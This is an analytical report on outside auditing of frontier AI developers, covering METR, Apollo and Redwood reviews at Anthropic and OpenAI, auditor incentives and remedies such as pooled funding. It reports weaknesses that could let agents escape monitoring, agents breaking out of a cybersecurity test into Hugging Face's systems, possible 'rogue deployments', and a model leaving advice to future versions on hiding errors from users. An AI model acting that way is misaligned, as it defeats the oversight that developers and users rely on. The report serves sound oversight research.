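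METR distinguished between kinds of evidence in two ways. It tried to point out wherever unpublished evidence had influenced a conclusion, and it rated each of Anthropic's claims separately on its supporting information, the quality of its reasoning, and METR's agreement with it. Because METR had both the redacted and unredacted versions of the report, it could also confirm that Anthropic had marked its redactions where they occurred. METR agreed that the risk was low but objected that the models might reason about bad aims without writing anything down.

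### A survey of 16 employees

In a later review, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about a model's risk but not the evidence for it. Anthropic had argued in February 2026 that its newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its tests of the model's autonomy no longer helped much, because the model had reached the top of the scale on most of them. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

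The survey's main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR objected that someone who chose it might think the chance was 1% or 49%. Employees were also told in the opening statement that their answers would help the company rule a higher level of risk in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

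Five of the 16 employees at first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of them had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of these conversations.

A one-sided follow-up can mislead even without pressure. Suppose two of the five had misread the question, as had two of the eleven who gave the reassuring answer. If the company speaks only to the five, it corrects the two mistakes that made the model look capable but not the two that made it look weak. Developers can bias any set of measurements this way by rechecking only the bad results.

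METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. It said that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish the conclusion and that, without the outside evidence, it would probably have asked for much more information. A reader can therefore accept METR's verdict without giving any weight to the survey. This wouldn't work for a model that a company uses only internally, because it would have no record of public use.

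In March 2026, METR had reached a similar position on Anthropic's separate sabotage report for the same model. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without a major incident (METR, 2026).

Anthropic had promised corrections to the February report but had not yet made them, so METR wrote one review of the report as it stood and another that assumed the corrections, which removed two objections. An appendix lists both objections. METR (2026) committed to publishing another review if the revised report differed in ways that changed its opinions. Readers can therefore compare the promised corrections with the final text.

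### Private evidence from four companies

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, covered facts that outsiders normally cannot learn. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the organization had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information such as how the companies used them. METR could test the models itself, but it needed the companies' documents and answers for much of the other information.

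METR concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without people knowing. None of the four companies had a commercial reason to want that conclusion, so they are less likely to have shaped the evidence to produce it, although they could still have withheld evidence of something worse.

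METR wrote a private report for each company and a public report of more than 300 pages for the industry, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements. The private reports let a company discuss sensitive details with its auditor, but outsiders have to trust METR to include everything important in the public one.

Redwood Research has criticised a different part of the reasoning. It argues that Anthropic and METR both depend on claims that their assessments are reliable, and that neither capability tests nor exercises in which auditors search for planted faults strongly support those claims. If the criticism is right, more honest developers wouldn't solve the problem, because an auditor with accurate documents and full access to a model might still not know how often its own methods miss a hidden aim.

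### Confirming an assessment or testing independently

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by frontier developers, distinguishes confirming a developer's assessment from testing independently. METR's reviews of Anthropic are mostly confirmation, since Anthropic chose the claims and gathered most of the evidence. OpenAI describes some outside work on its models as open-ended testing, in which evaluators use their own methods to draw their own conclusions about a capability. For GPT-5, this included tests of deception and cyberattacks.

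An auditor who confirms a developer's claims can examine more for the same effort, because the auditor doesn't have to build everything from scratch. But the auditor then starts from the developer's list of risks and its way of arguing about them. An independent test can find a problem the developer never considered, if the auditor has enough time and knows the system well enough to look in the right place.

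The audits of 2025 and 2026 don't fit neatly into any one of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose. METR's first review resembles the second level because it lasted more than two months and drew on internal documents, but that level also requires the auditor to reproduce the developer's tests, and METR didn't reproduce Anthropic's. METR also accepted the computing estimates, which belongs at the lowest level, where auditors take most statements at face value. Giving each conclusion its own level would therefore be more informative than giving one to the whole audit. With a single level, readers may assume that the auditor checked every conclusion as thoroughly as the best-supported one.

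### Faults found and fixes reported

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research tried a closer arrangement at OpenAI. Each sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied both researchers on site and gave them devices that couldn't leave the building, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

The two researchers examined the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents and found several weaknesses that could have let agents escape monitoring or exceed their permissions. They based these findings on what they could inspect themselves. OpenAI later told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood reported this but said they hadn't verified the fixes.

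With that one addition, the reviewers distinguished a tested finding from a developer's assurance. The assurance covers only weaknesses that affected production safeguards. The review applies to the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding that monitoring during the exercise.

An auditor could check such repairs with fairly little effort by repeating the attempts that worked before. It should also try variations on them, because a developer may have blocked the exact method in the report and left a similar one open. OpenAI and METR have since reached a preliminary agreement on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, which would be a good opportunity to run these checks.

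OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the reviewers agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers couldn't reveal on their own that it had done so. There are good reasons not to publish instructions for defeating a safeguard, but unless readers know where a company has removed something, they can't tell whether the reviewers found no problem in a part of the system or the company omitted one. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

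### METR's place inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute the removal without revealing the information.

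This is a considerable change. In the review of the 16-person survey, Anthropic could still have stopped publication altogether, though it didn't. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that the company now also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. An auditor who can ask many people informally, and then check their answers in the company's systems, depends much less on a formal answer from management.

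Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for outside evaluators, and only METR is at the top. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is at the lowest level, so readers shouldn't interpret its silence on a point the same way as METR's.

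### The four claims Apollo will examine

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company describes the access as "deep" and says that assessors will receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and saved versions of models. Each organisation has a different task:

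- Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, will send six people for four months.
- Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI find faults during training. It will publish some results, but its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including anything that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. It can set its own priorities within that run.
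- Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are sufficient. In 2027 it also plans to study how the company uses the results to decide on a release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

Apollo's task is the most useful for separating tests from statements because OpenAI has written down the claims in advance. The claims appear in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developer's intentions or controls. The table sorts the evidence for each claim by what Apollo could test with the access OpenAI has described.

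| Claim | What Apollo can test | What still depends on OpenAI's word |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Whether the training data and reward records it receives favoured subversion, and how saved versions of the model behave | That the records are complete, and that nobody changed the training without recording it |
| Strong tests do not provoke subversion | How the models respond to Apollo's own tests | That these are the models OpenAI uses or releases, and that it has disclosed all its own unfavourable results |
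| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Whether flagged cases, and any logs it receives, contain attempts | That the logs cover all internal use, and that staff have reported what they noticed |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Whether monitors catch examples that Apollo creates | That these monitors were running throughout, and that training hadn't taught the model to hide its reasoning |

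The claim about internal use is especially hard to establish because even a large sample with no counterexamples can't prove it, though a single clear one would refute it. If Apollo read 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and found no attempt at subversion, it could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about one session in 1,000 contained an attempt it would recognise. Across a million sessions, that would still allow for up to about 1,000 sessions with such an attempt.

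That claim therefore depends largely on OpenAI's assurance and its monitors. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a lawsuit filed in November, California's attorney general alleged that this was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Losing control of a model isn't the same as subversion, so Apollo will have to define subversion before it can decide which incidents count.

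Neither testing nor honesty can fully settle the claim about detectable reasoning. Apollo can create examples of subversion and test whether a monitor detects them, but real subversion may look different. OpenAI's staff could sincerely believe that their monitors would catch real subversion and be wrong.

A narrow scope can also make a claim easier to defend. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI had earlier disclosed that during training, a model called GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving advice for its future versions on hiding errors from users. A favourable finding about other models or a later period would be compatible with that disclosure, so Apollo's report will have to state the limits of each conclusion next to it.

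### When an employee tells Apollo something

Apollo can't publish information from its conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks of a training run. Apollo might find the gap in the monitoring records and publish it as its own finding. If the records are inconclusive, it can ask OpenAI to attest to the gap. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can't publish what the engineer said, but it can report that it couldn't establish whether monitoring covered the whole run and that OpenAI declined to attest.

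The rule has advantages. An employee may be mistaken or may know about only part of a system, and a company can fairly object to having an offhand remark published as fact. A formal attestation also makes the company answerable for the statement. But OpenAI can choose what it attests to, and attesting to a statement doesn't verify it. Apollo should label attested facts differently from those it has found in the records.

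A refusal to attest is stronger evidence against a claim if OpenAI rarely refuses for harmless reasons. Suppose an employee says that monitoring covered the whole run, and Apollo thinks this is 80% likely to be true. Suppose also that OpenAI would attest to it 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. An attestation would then raise the probability to 97% (a likelihood ratio of 9), and a refusal would lower it to 31%.

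If OpenAI's lawyers blocked half of all attestations, whatever the facts, OpenAI would attest 45% of the time when the statement is true and 5% when it is false. An attestation would still have a likelihood ratio of 9, but a refusal would lower the probability that the statement is true only from 80% to 70%. A refusal by a company that routinely refuses is therefore only weak evidence against it. Apollo could reduce this problem by publishing how many attestations it requested, how many OpenAI declined and what subjects they concerned. It could also request attestations to both favourable and unfavourable statements, to reveal any pattern in the refusals.

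Under US standards, financial auditors can't give a company's accounts a clean opinion if management refuses to sign the written representations they need. Apollo's weaker rule allows it to disclose a refusal and decide the consequences itself. Apollo could adopt something like the auditors' practice by declining to endorse any of the four claims that depends on a fact OpenAI refuses to attest to.

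### Who chooses the employees

Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest names. If other employees approach its researchers, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. These restrictions have drawn some of the sharpest criticism of the November agreements. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help an outsider find blind spots. She also complained that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

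OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't yet on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. It added that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

The right to suggest interviewees is useful, but it doesn't replace the freedom to choose them. Suppose 40 people worked on a training run and four of them know about an unrecorded problem, which they would mention if asked. If Apollo interviews eight people at random, it has a 61% chance of reaching at least one of the four. If OpenAI picks the eight and leaves out those four, the chance is zero. Even an honest company might leave them out because it considers other people better informed. If Apollo picked four people at random and OpenAI picked the other four, the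 chance would still be at least 36%.

Private interviews with staff would also help, because employees take a bigger risk by mentioning a problem if they have to speak through the company or know it will learn about the conversation. METR proposed in October 2026 that developers allow such interviews. Its own arrangement at Anthropic in 2025 came closer to this than Apollo's does, though METR had completed only one interview when it published.

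### What readers get to see

Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and their planned work, but argues that the November agreements fall short of this promise. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord, whose terms are less demanding. Apollo calls its agreement an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

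The other main dispute is over redaction. Reuters reported that developers worry about rivals learning their trade secrets, and that the same information can be important for judging a model's risks. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data from Apollo, or ask for findings to be redacted, merely because they are unfavourable. But OpenAI can withhold data for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and can ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Outsiders will seldom be able to tell whether these reasons are genuine.

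| Arrangement | Publication | Redactions | Contact with staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic, October 2025 | Anthropic reviewed the text and changed nothing | METR could comment on those in Anthropic's report | Volunteers, and others whom METR could contact privately |
| METR's review of Anthropic, May 2026 | Anthropic could veto it but didn't | METR could indicate any; Anthropic made none | Shared messaging channel |
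| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Broad summary only | Reviewers couldn't independently disclose them | Some technical staff |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | No veto | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | Anthropic encourages staff to share information |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Apollo publishes its own conclusions | OpenAI can request them; Apollo can explain their effect | Employees whom OpenAI approves |

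Apollo Research has argued that an outside assessor can examine sensitive material and publish only the conclusion, which makes the developer's claims more credible without revealing how the developer trains its models. This arrangement is reasonable when the alternative is no outside check at all. But readers then have to trust the assessor's judgement in place of the developer's, so they need to know what the assessor saw and what it couldn't see.

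Companies tend to advertise the access they grant, and readers can easily mistake that access for evidence that a model is safe. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that developers still have considerable control over which risks outsiders investigate. OpenAI answers that access gives assessors the evidence and context they need to find failures the company hadn't anticipated. That may well be true, but it doesn't tell readers what assessors have found. In its review of the 16-person survey, METR judged the available evidence inadequate, though it had no complaint about how Anthropic presented it.

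### What the law requires

These arrangements are voluntary, but the law now requires some of the reports they rely on. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments that includes the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027.

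Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later.

None of these three laws requires a developer to commission a regular outside audit of its models. The EU's comes closest, because it lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Developers who sign the voluntary code of practice under the Act also commit to outside evaluation, with some exceptions. NPR noted that the pledge six companies made at the White House in September 2026 to work with an outside auditor or evaluator is also voluntary.

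A legal duty to report can still make a statement more credible if a false one has consequences. California's law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, and allows fines of up to \$1 million per violation. In the earlier example, a false report lets a company release a model three months early and gain \$500 million. A \$1 million fine would deter that lie only if the state exposed at least 99.8% of such lies. The fine alone therefore gives an auditor little reason to trust a report on which a major release depends. The risk of lawsuits, lost customers and a damaged reputation may deter a company more, but an auditor would have to estimate those effects separately for each company.

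## When the tester depends on the developer

So far, this report has given the auditor's own test results full weight. But an auditor can also gain from a favourable result, because the developer may pay its fee or decide whether it gets access next year. Outsiders see only what the auditor publishes, so if the auditor depends on the developer, they have to discount its test results as well as the developer's self-reports.

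### A pass from a tester who hides failures

In the earlier example of 300 programming tasks, the developer claims a rate of one deletion in 10,000 tasks, and the alternative is one in 100. An outsider who gives the claim a 20% chance and trusts the auditor raises this to 83% after a clean result. If the auditor reports half of its failed tests as clean, a model with the higher deletion rate is reported clean 52% of the time, because it passes 5% of the time and the auditor hides half of the other 95%. The likelihood ratio of a reported clean result drops from about 20 to 1.9, and the outsider's belief in the claim rises only to 32%.

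If good models always pass, bad models pass with probability $m$, and the auditor hides a share $h$ of failures, the ratio for a reported pass is:

$$\frac{1}{m+h(1-m)}$$

If the auditor hides half of all failures ($h = 1/2$), the ratio can't exceed 2 even if the test catches every bad model, so a longer or better-designed test adds almost nothing. The ratio can reach 10 only if the auditor hides fewer than one failure in ten.

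An auditor can also distort its results less openly, for instance by blaming half of the deletions on the user. At a rate of one in 100, the 300 tasks produce three deletions on average, and the auditor has to blame all of them on the user to report a clean result. The ratio is then 4.4, and the outsider's belief rises to 53%. Either way, a reported failure remains strong evidence as long as the auditor has no reason to invent one.

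### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Researchers measured how many failures auditors hid in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a firm that the plant hires and pays. As safeguards, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their licence for a false report. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that could cost 40,000 to carry out properly, which suggests that auditors often skipped the measurements.

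Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. They left 240 plants under the old rules and changed four things for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings.
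- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported 7% of airborne particle readings as above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious.

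The table covers all pollutants. Its last two rows are calculated from the published figures, assuming that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation.

| | Old rules | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Share of violations that auditors hid | 65% | 14% |
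| Likelihood ratio of a reported pass | 1.5 | 7 |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under the old and new systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the reform did more than attract honest firms.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average, or 0.11 lower if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for the worst violations.

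The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all four and the sample was too small to test them separately. Relative to the trend and to the other plants, reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy began to affect pay, but something else could have changed at the same time. The changes probably depend on one another. A higher fee doesn't stop a plant from paying the auditor extra for a clean report, and repeat readings do little if plants can still hire the most lenient auditor. Copying only one of the changes might therefore not produce an 80% reduction.

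3ie, which helped fund the study, reports that the regulator responded by moving to change its rules to make audits independent. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other sectors. In AI, two competent evaluators of the same agent can differ by ten points because they use different scaffolds, whereas two teams that measure the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings. Paying evaluators to agree with a second test could therefore penalize the better evaluator, a problem that random assignment and central payment don't have.

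### Paying for faults or for vigilance

A government might instead pay auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Both eyes open*, call this an adversarial incentive and use game theory to show how it can fail. In their model, a thorough auditor has an extra cost of 1 and catches 60% of unsafe companies, while a careless one catches none. The government can't tell which kind an auditor is, but companies find out before deciding whether to be safe.

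If a thorough auditor deters every company from unsafe behaviour, it catches nobody and earns no bounty. It therefore does better by becoming careless, and the companies then start behaving unsafely.

Bova and colleagues use the term "vigilant incentive" for a scheme in which the government pays every auditor and takes the money back from any that let an unsafe company through. The table gives an auditor's payoff when the bounty or payment is 1.2.

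| Companies are | Bounty, thorough auditor | Bounty, careless auditor | Vigilant, thorough auditor | Vigilant, careless auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only under a thorough auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The vigilant payment makes thorough auditing worthwhile when companies respond to it. If companies are safe anyway, careless auditors earn more than thorough ones, so auditors can grow complacent until some companies become unsafe again. If nothing deters the companies, neither payment is large enough to make thorough auditing worthwhile.

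The most demanding assumption is that the government learns of every unsafe company that an auditor misses. Suppose it learns of only a share $v$. In the first row, a careless auditor then keeps its payment with probability $1-v$, so an auditor earns more by being thorough only if the payment exceeds the extra cost divided by $v$. If the government learns of one miss in ten, the payment must be more than ten times the extra cost. For a hidden aim in a model that a company uses only internally, $v$ could be close to zero.

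Bova and colleagues also assume a government that can force companies to accept an auditor, and they leave out favours a company might do for a lenient auditor. Their simulated market has 50 AI companies. The benefits of paying auditors were weaker when they concentrated the market in ten companies, which is still more than frontier AI has.

They warn that reputation can also act as a bounty. If evaluators win attention and later work mainly by exposing misbehaviour, an evaluator whose presence kept a developer careful may get little credit, and could even be tempted to exaggerate its findings.

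### When the user knows something too

People who rely on an audit sometimes have their own information, which can change how hard the auditor works. Gao, Lu and Yang (2026) study this in *Audit the Auditors* with a model of financial auditing. An auditor chooses how much effort to spend looking for a flaw in a project and gives a clean opinion if it finds none. A user of the audit can then pay for a further check, and the auditor suffers a loss if this check reveals a missed flaw.

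A user with good information of its own checks mainly when something is wrong. This makes a careless auditor more likely to suffer the loss, so the auditor works harder. A user without such information has less reason to check a clean opinion, and the auditor knows this. That user can do better by committing to a level of checking before the auditor starts work, as a public inspectorate might.

The formulas give the following results when half of all projects have a flaw and the incentives to audit and to check are both 0.8 (each must be below 1).

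| The user | Flaws the auditor finds | Missed flaws the user finds | Flaws both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no information and decides afterwards | 15% | 37% | 54% |
| Has no information and commits in advance | 19% | 48% | 42% |
| Has perfect information and decides afterwards | 32% | 80% | 14% |

Between these extremes, the user prefers to rely on its own judgement only if its information is good enough. Expensive checks make commitment more attractive, because a user who decides afterwards will be reluctant to pay for them.

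A regulator of frontier AI could get such information from incident reports, cloud providers' records or tests by rival companies, and use it to choose which clean evaluations to repeat. A developer's own reports might also help, but Gao, Lu and Yang assume that the user's information doesn't share the auditor's mistakes, and a developer that has misled its evaluator has probably misled the regulator in the same way. The auditor in their model may be lazy but never lies about what it finds, so the model covers neglect but not concealed failures like those in Gujarat.

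### Money and acquaintance among AI evaluators

According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), frontier developers increasingly rely on a few small organisations, most of them nonprofits, and it is still unsettled who should pay for their work. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, which rules out the most direct form of the conflict of interest in Gujarat, but other ties are harder to avoid.

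*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left the company to work at METR. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models.

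*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a critique of the AI Evaluator Forum, finds that some of its twelve member organisations share funders and board members. The Forum published AEF-1, the voluntary standard for outside evaluations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard overlooks evaluators' recent employment and pending job offers, and lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

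These gaps are real, and disclosure would easily close some of them. Bak-Coleman goes further and calls the evaluations captured, but ties alone don't prove that anyone changed a finding. METR's public record is ambiguous. METR rejected Anthropic's survey of 16 employees as evidence, which an evaluator anxious to please would probably not have done, yet it accepted the company's conclusion that the risk was very low. An honest evaluator of a low-risk model would have done both, but so might a biased one that wanted to look independent. Repeat readings settled this question in Gujarat, but nobody has repeated METR's assessments in the same way.

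### Access that the developer can withdraw

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's models, documents and staff to do its work. Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. He wrote this a month before Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's publications, but that agreement is also voluntary. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 can't address how the prospect of future access influences a current evaluation.

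Suppose an evaluator values next year's access at 10 and expects an unfavourable report to raise its chance of losing that access by 30 percentage points. Hiding the bad news is then worth 3 to it. If outsiders have only a 10% chance of discovering that it hid something, its loss from being discovered would have to be at least 30, three times the value of the access, to remove the incentive to hide the news. A nonprofit that depends entirely on being trusted may well value its reputation for honesty that much, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it does.

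A developer can also make its employees reluctant to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account, according to CNBC. Whoever is right, staff may tell evaluators less after such a dismissal, so if they raise no concerns in interviews, that is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

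### When the auditor's tools share the model's weaknesses

An evaluator with no financial or personal ties to the developer can still fail when the model it examines fails. The reviewers of the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and more material than they could read, so they delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. One reviewer wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

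People can catch ordinary errors by checking more carefully. Faults that every agent overlooks for the same reason are harder to notice, and they are more likely if the agents run on models related to the one under audit. For example, an input that tricks a model may also trick a closely related model that is meant to detect the trick.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a formula from reliability engineering for this problem. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that a shared weakness hides a fault from every related model, and $q$ the probability that a model misses it for reasons of its own. Then $k$ related models all miss the fault with probability:

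$$\gamma+(1-\gamma)q^k$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.2 and $q$ at 0.25, one model misses 40% of faults, two related models together miss 25%, and ten together miss just over 20%. Adding more related models can't bring this below 20%. One of these models and an unrelated model that also misses 40% would together miss 16%, if their errors are independent.

Models from different companies aren't fully independent either. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families gave about as much information as two independent ones. A person who repeats the most important checks shares no components with the models, though the same faults may be hard for both to detect.

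One proposal is to grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls the auditor, how many technical components it shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. An audit by an evaluator with no ties to the developer would therefore still get a low grade if the evaluator relied on the developer's own model to read logs that the developer could edit. This rule usefully directs attention to the weakest part of an audit. But the proposal's estimates of how many faults a typical audit finds depend on assumed rather than measured values of the parameter $\gamma$, so outsiders can't yet use the grades to determine how much to discount a result.

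### Four remedies

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly \$10 million to \$50 million. Evaluators could then no longer expect to win more business from a developer by being lenient, though the fund would still depend on the companies for its income. They suggest that an independent nonprofit run the fund, with input from industry and civil society, partly to ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling resources. They say funding alone isn't enough and also call for guaranteed access, regular rotation of evaluators and a protected channel for reporting interference.

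Having a third party assign the evaluator takes that choice away from the developer, and doesn't require a common fund. A regulator could draw an evaluator at random from an approved list. But with perhaps a dozen organisations in the field, a random draw will often pick someone with friends at the company, and only a few may have the skills to test for a given risk. The regulator could exclude evaluators with close ties before the draw, but this would make the list even shorter.

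Current legislative proposals mostly let developers choose their own verifiers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme with up to five such verifiers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under such schemes developers would typically select and pay whoever certifies them, and recommends compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to assess the risk accurately.

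But an insurer cares only about losses it might have to pay. If a policy pays at most \$1 billion and an accident could do \$100 billion of damage, the insurer has no financial reason to worry about the other \$99 billion. Insurers also can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist, as CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify this kind of information. A blog post published by LawAI, whose author works for an AI insurance company, raises the possibility that insurers' checks will become a box-ticking exercise. So insurance may create demand for honest tests without providing them.

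The fourth remedy is a repeat test by a second auditor. In the opening example, a reported pass from the auditor that hides half of the failures it finds raises belief in the developer's claim from 20% to 32%. A second pass on 300 fresh tasks, from an auditor that hides nothing, raises it to 90%. If the second auditor also hides half of the failures it finds, but decides independently, belief rises only to 47%. If the two auditors always hide failures in the same cases, perhaps because both fear losing access, belief stays at about a third. A second test therefore adds much more evidence when the second auditor has a different funder, different tools and no hope of future work from the developer.

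| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | A lenient evaluator earns no more from the developer | Access, job offers, personal ties |
| Assignment by a third party | The developer can't shop for leniency | A small field, access, shared tools |
| Liability insurance | Someone with money at stake wants an accurate result | Losses above the policy limit, poor information |
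| Repeat tests | Hidden failures can come to light | Weaknesses and pressures common to both auditors |

The first two remedies and the last are close to what Duflo and colleagues combined in Gujarat, and a regulator could try them together on frontier models. Money need not be the obstacle, since the available estimates, though uncertain, suggest that even the most demanding audits might cost several million dollars a year. At that price, \$10 million from each company could pay for an audit and at least a partial repeat. Access is harder to arrange, because most evaluators of frontier models still need the developer's invitation, whereas Gujarat's regulator could have the water and electricity cut off at a plant that refused to submit an audit.
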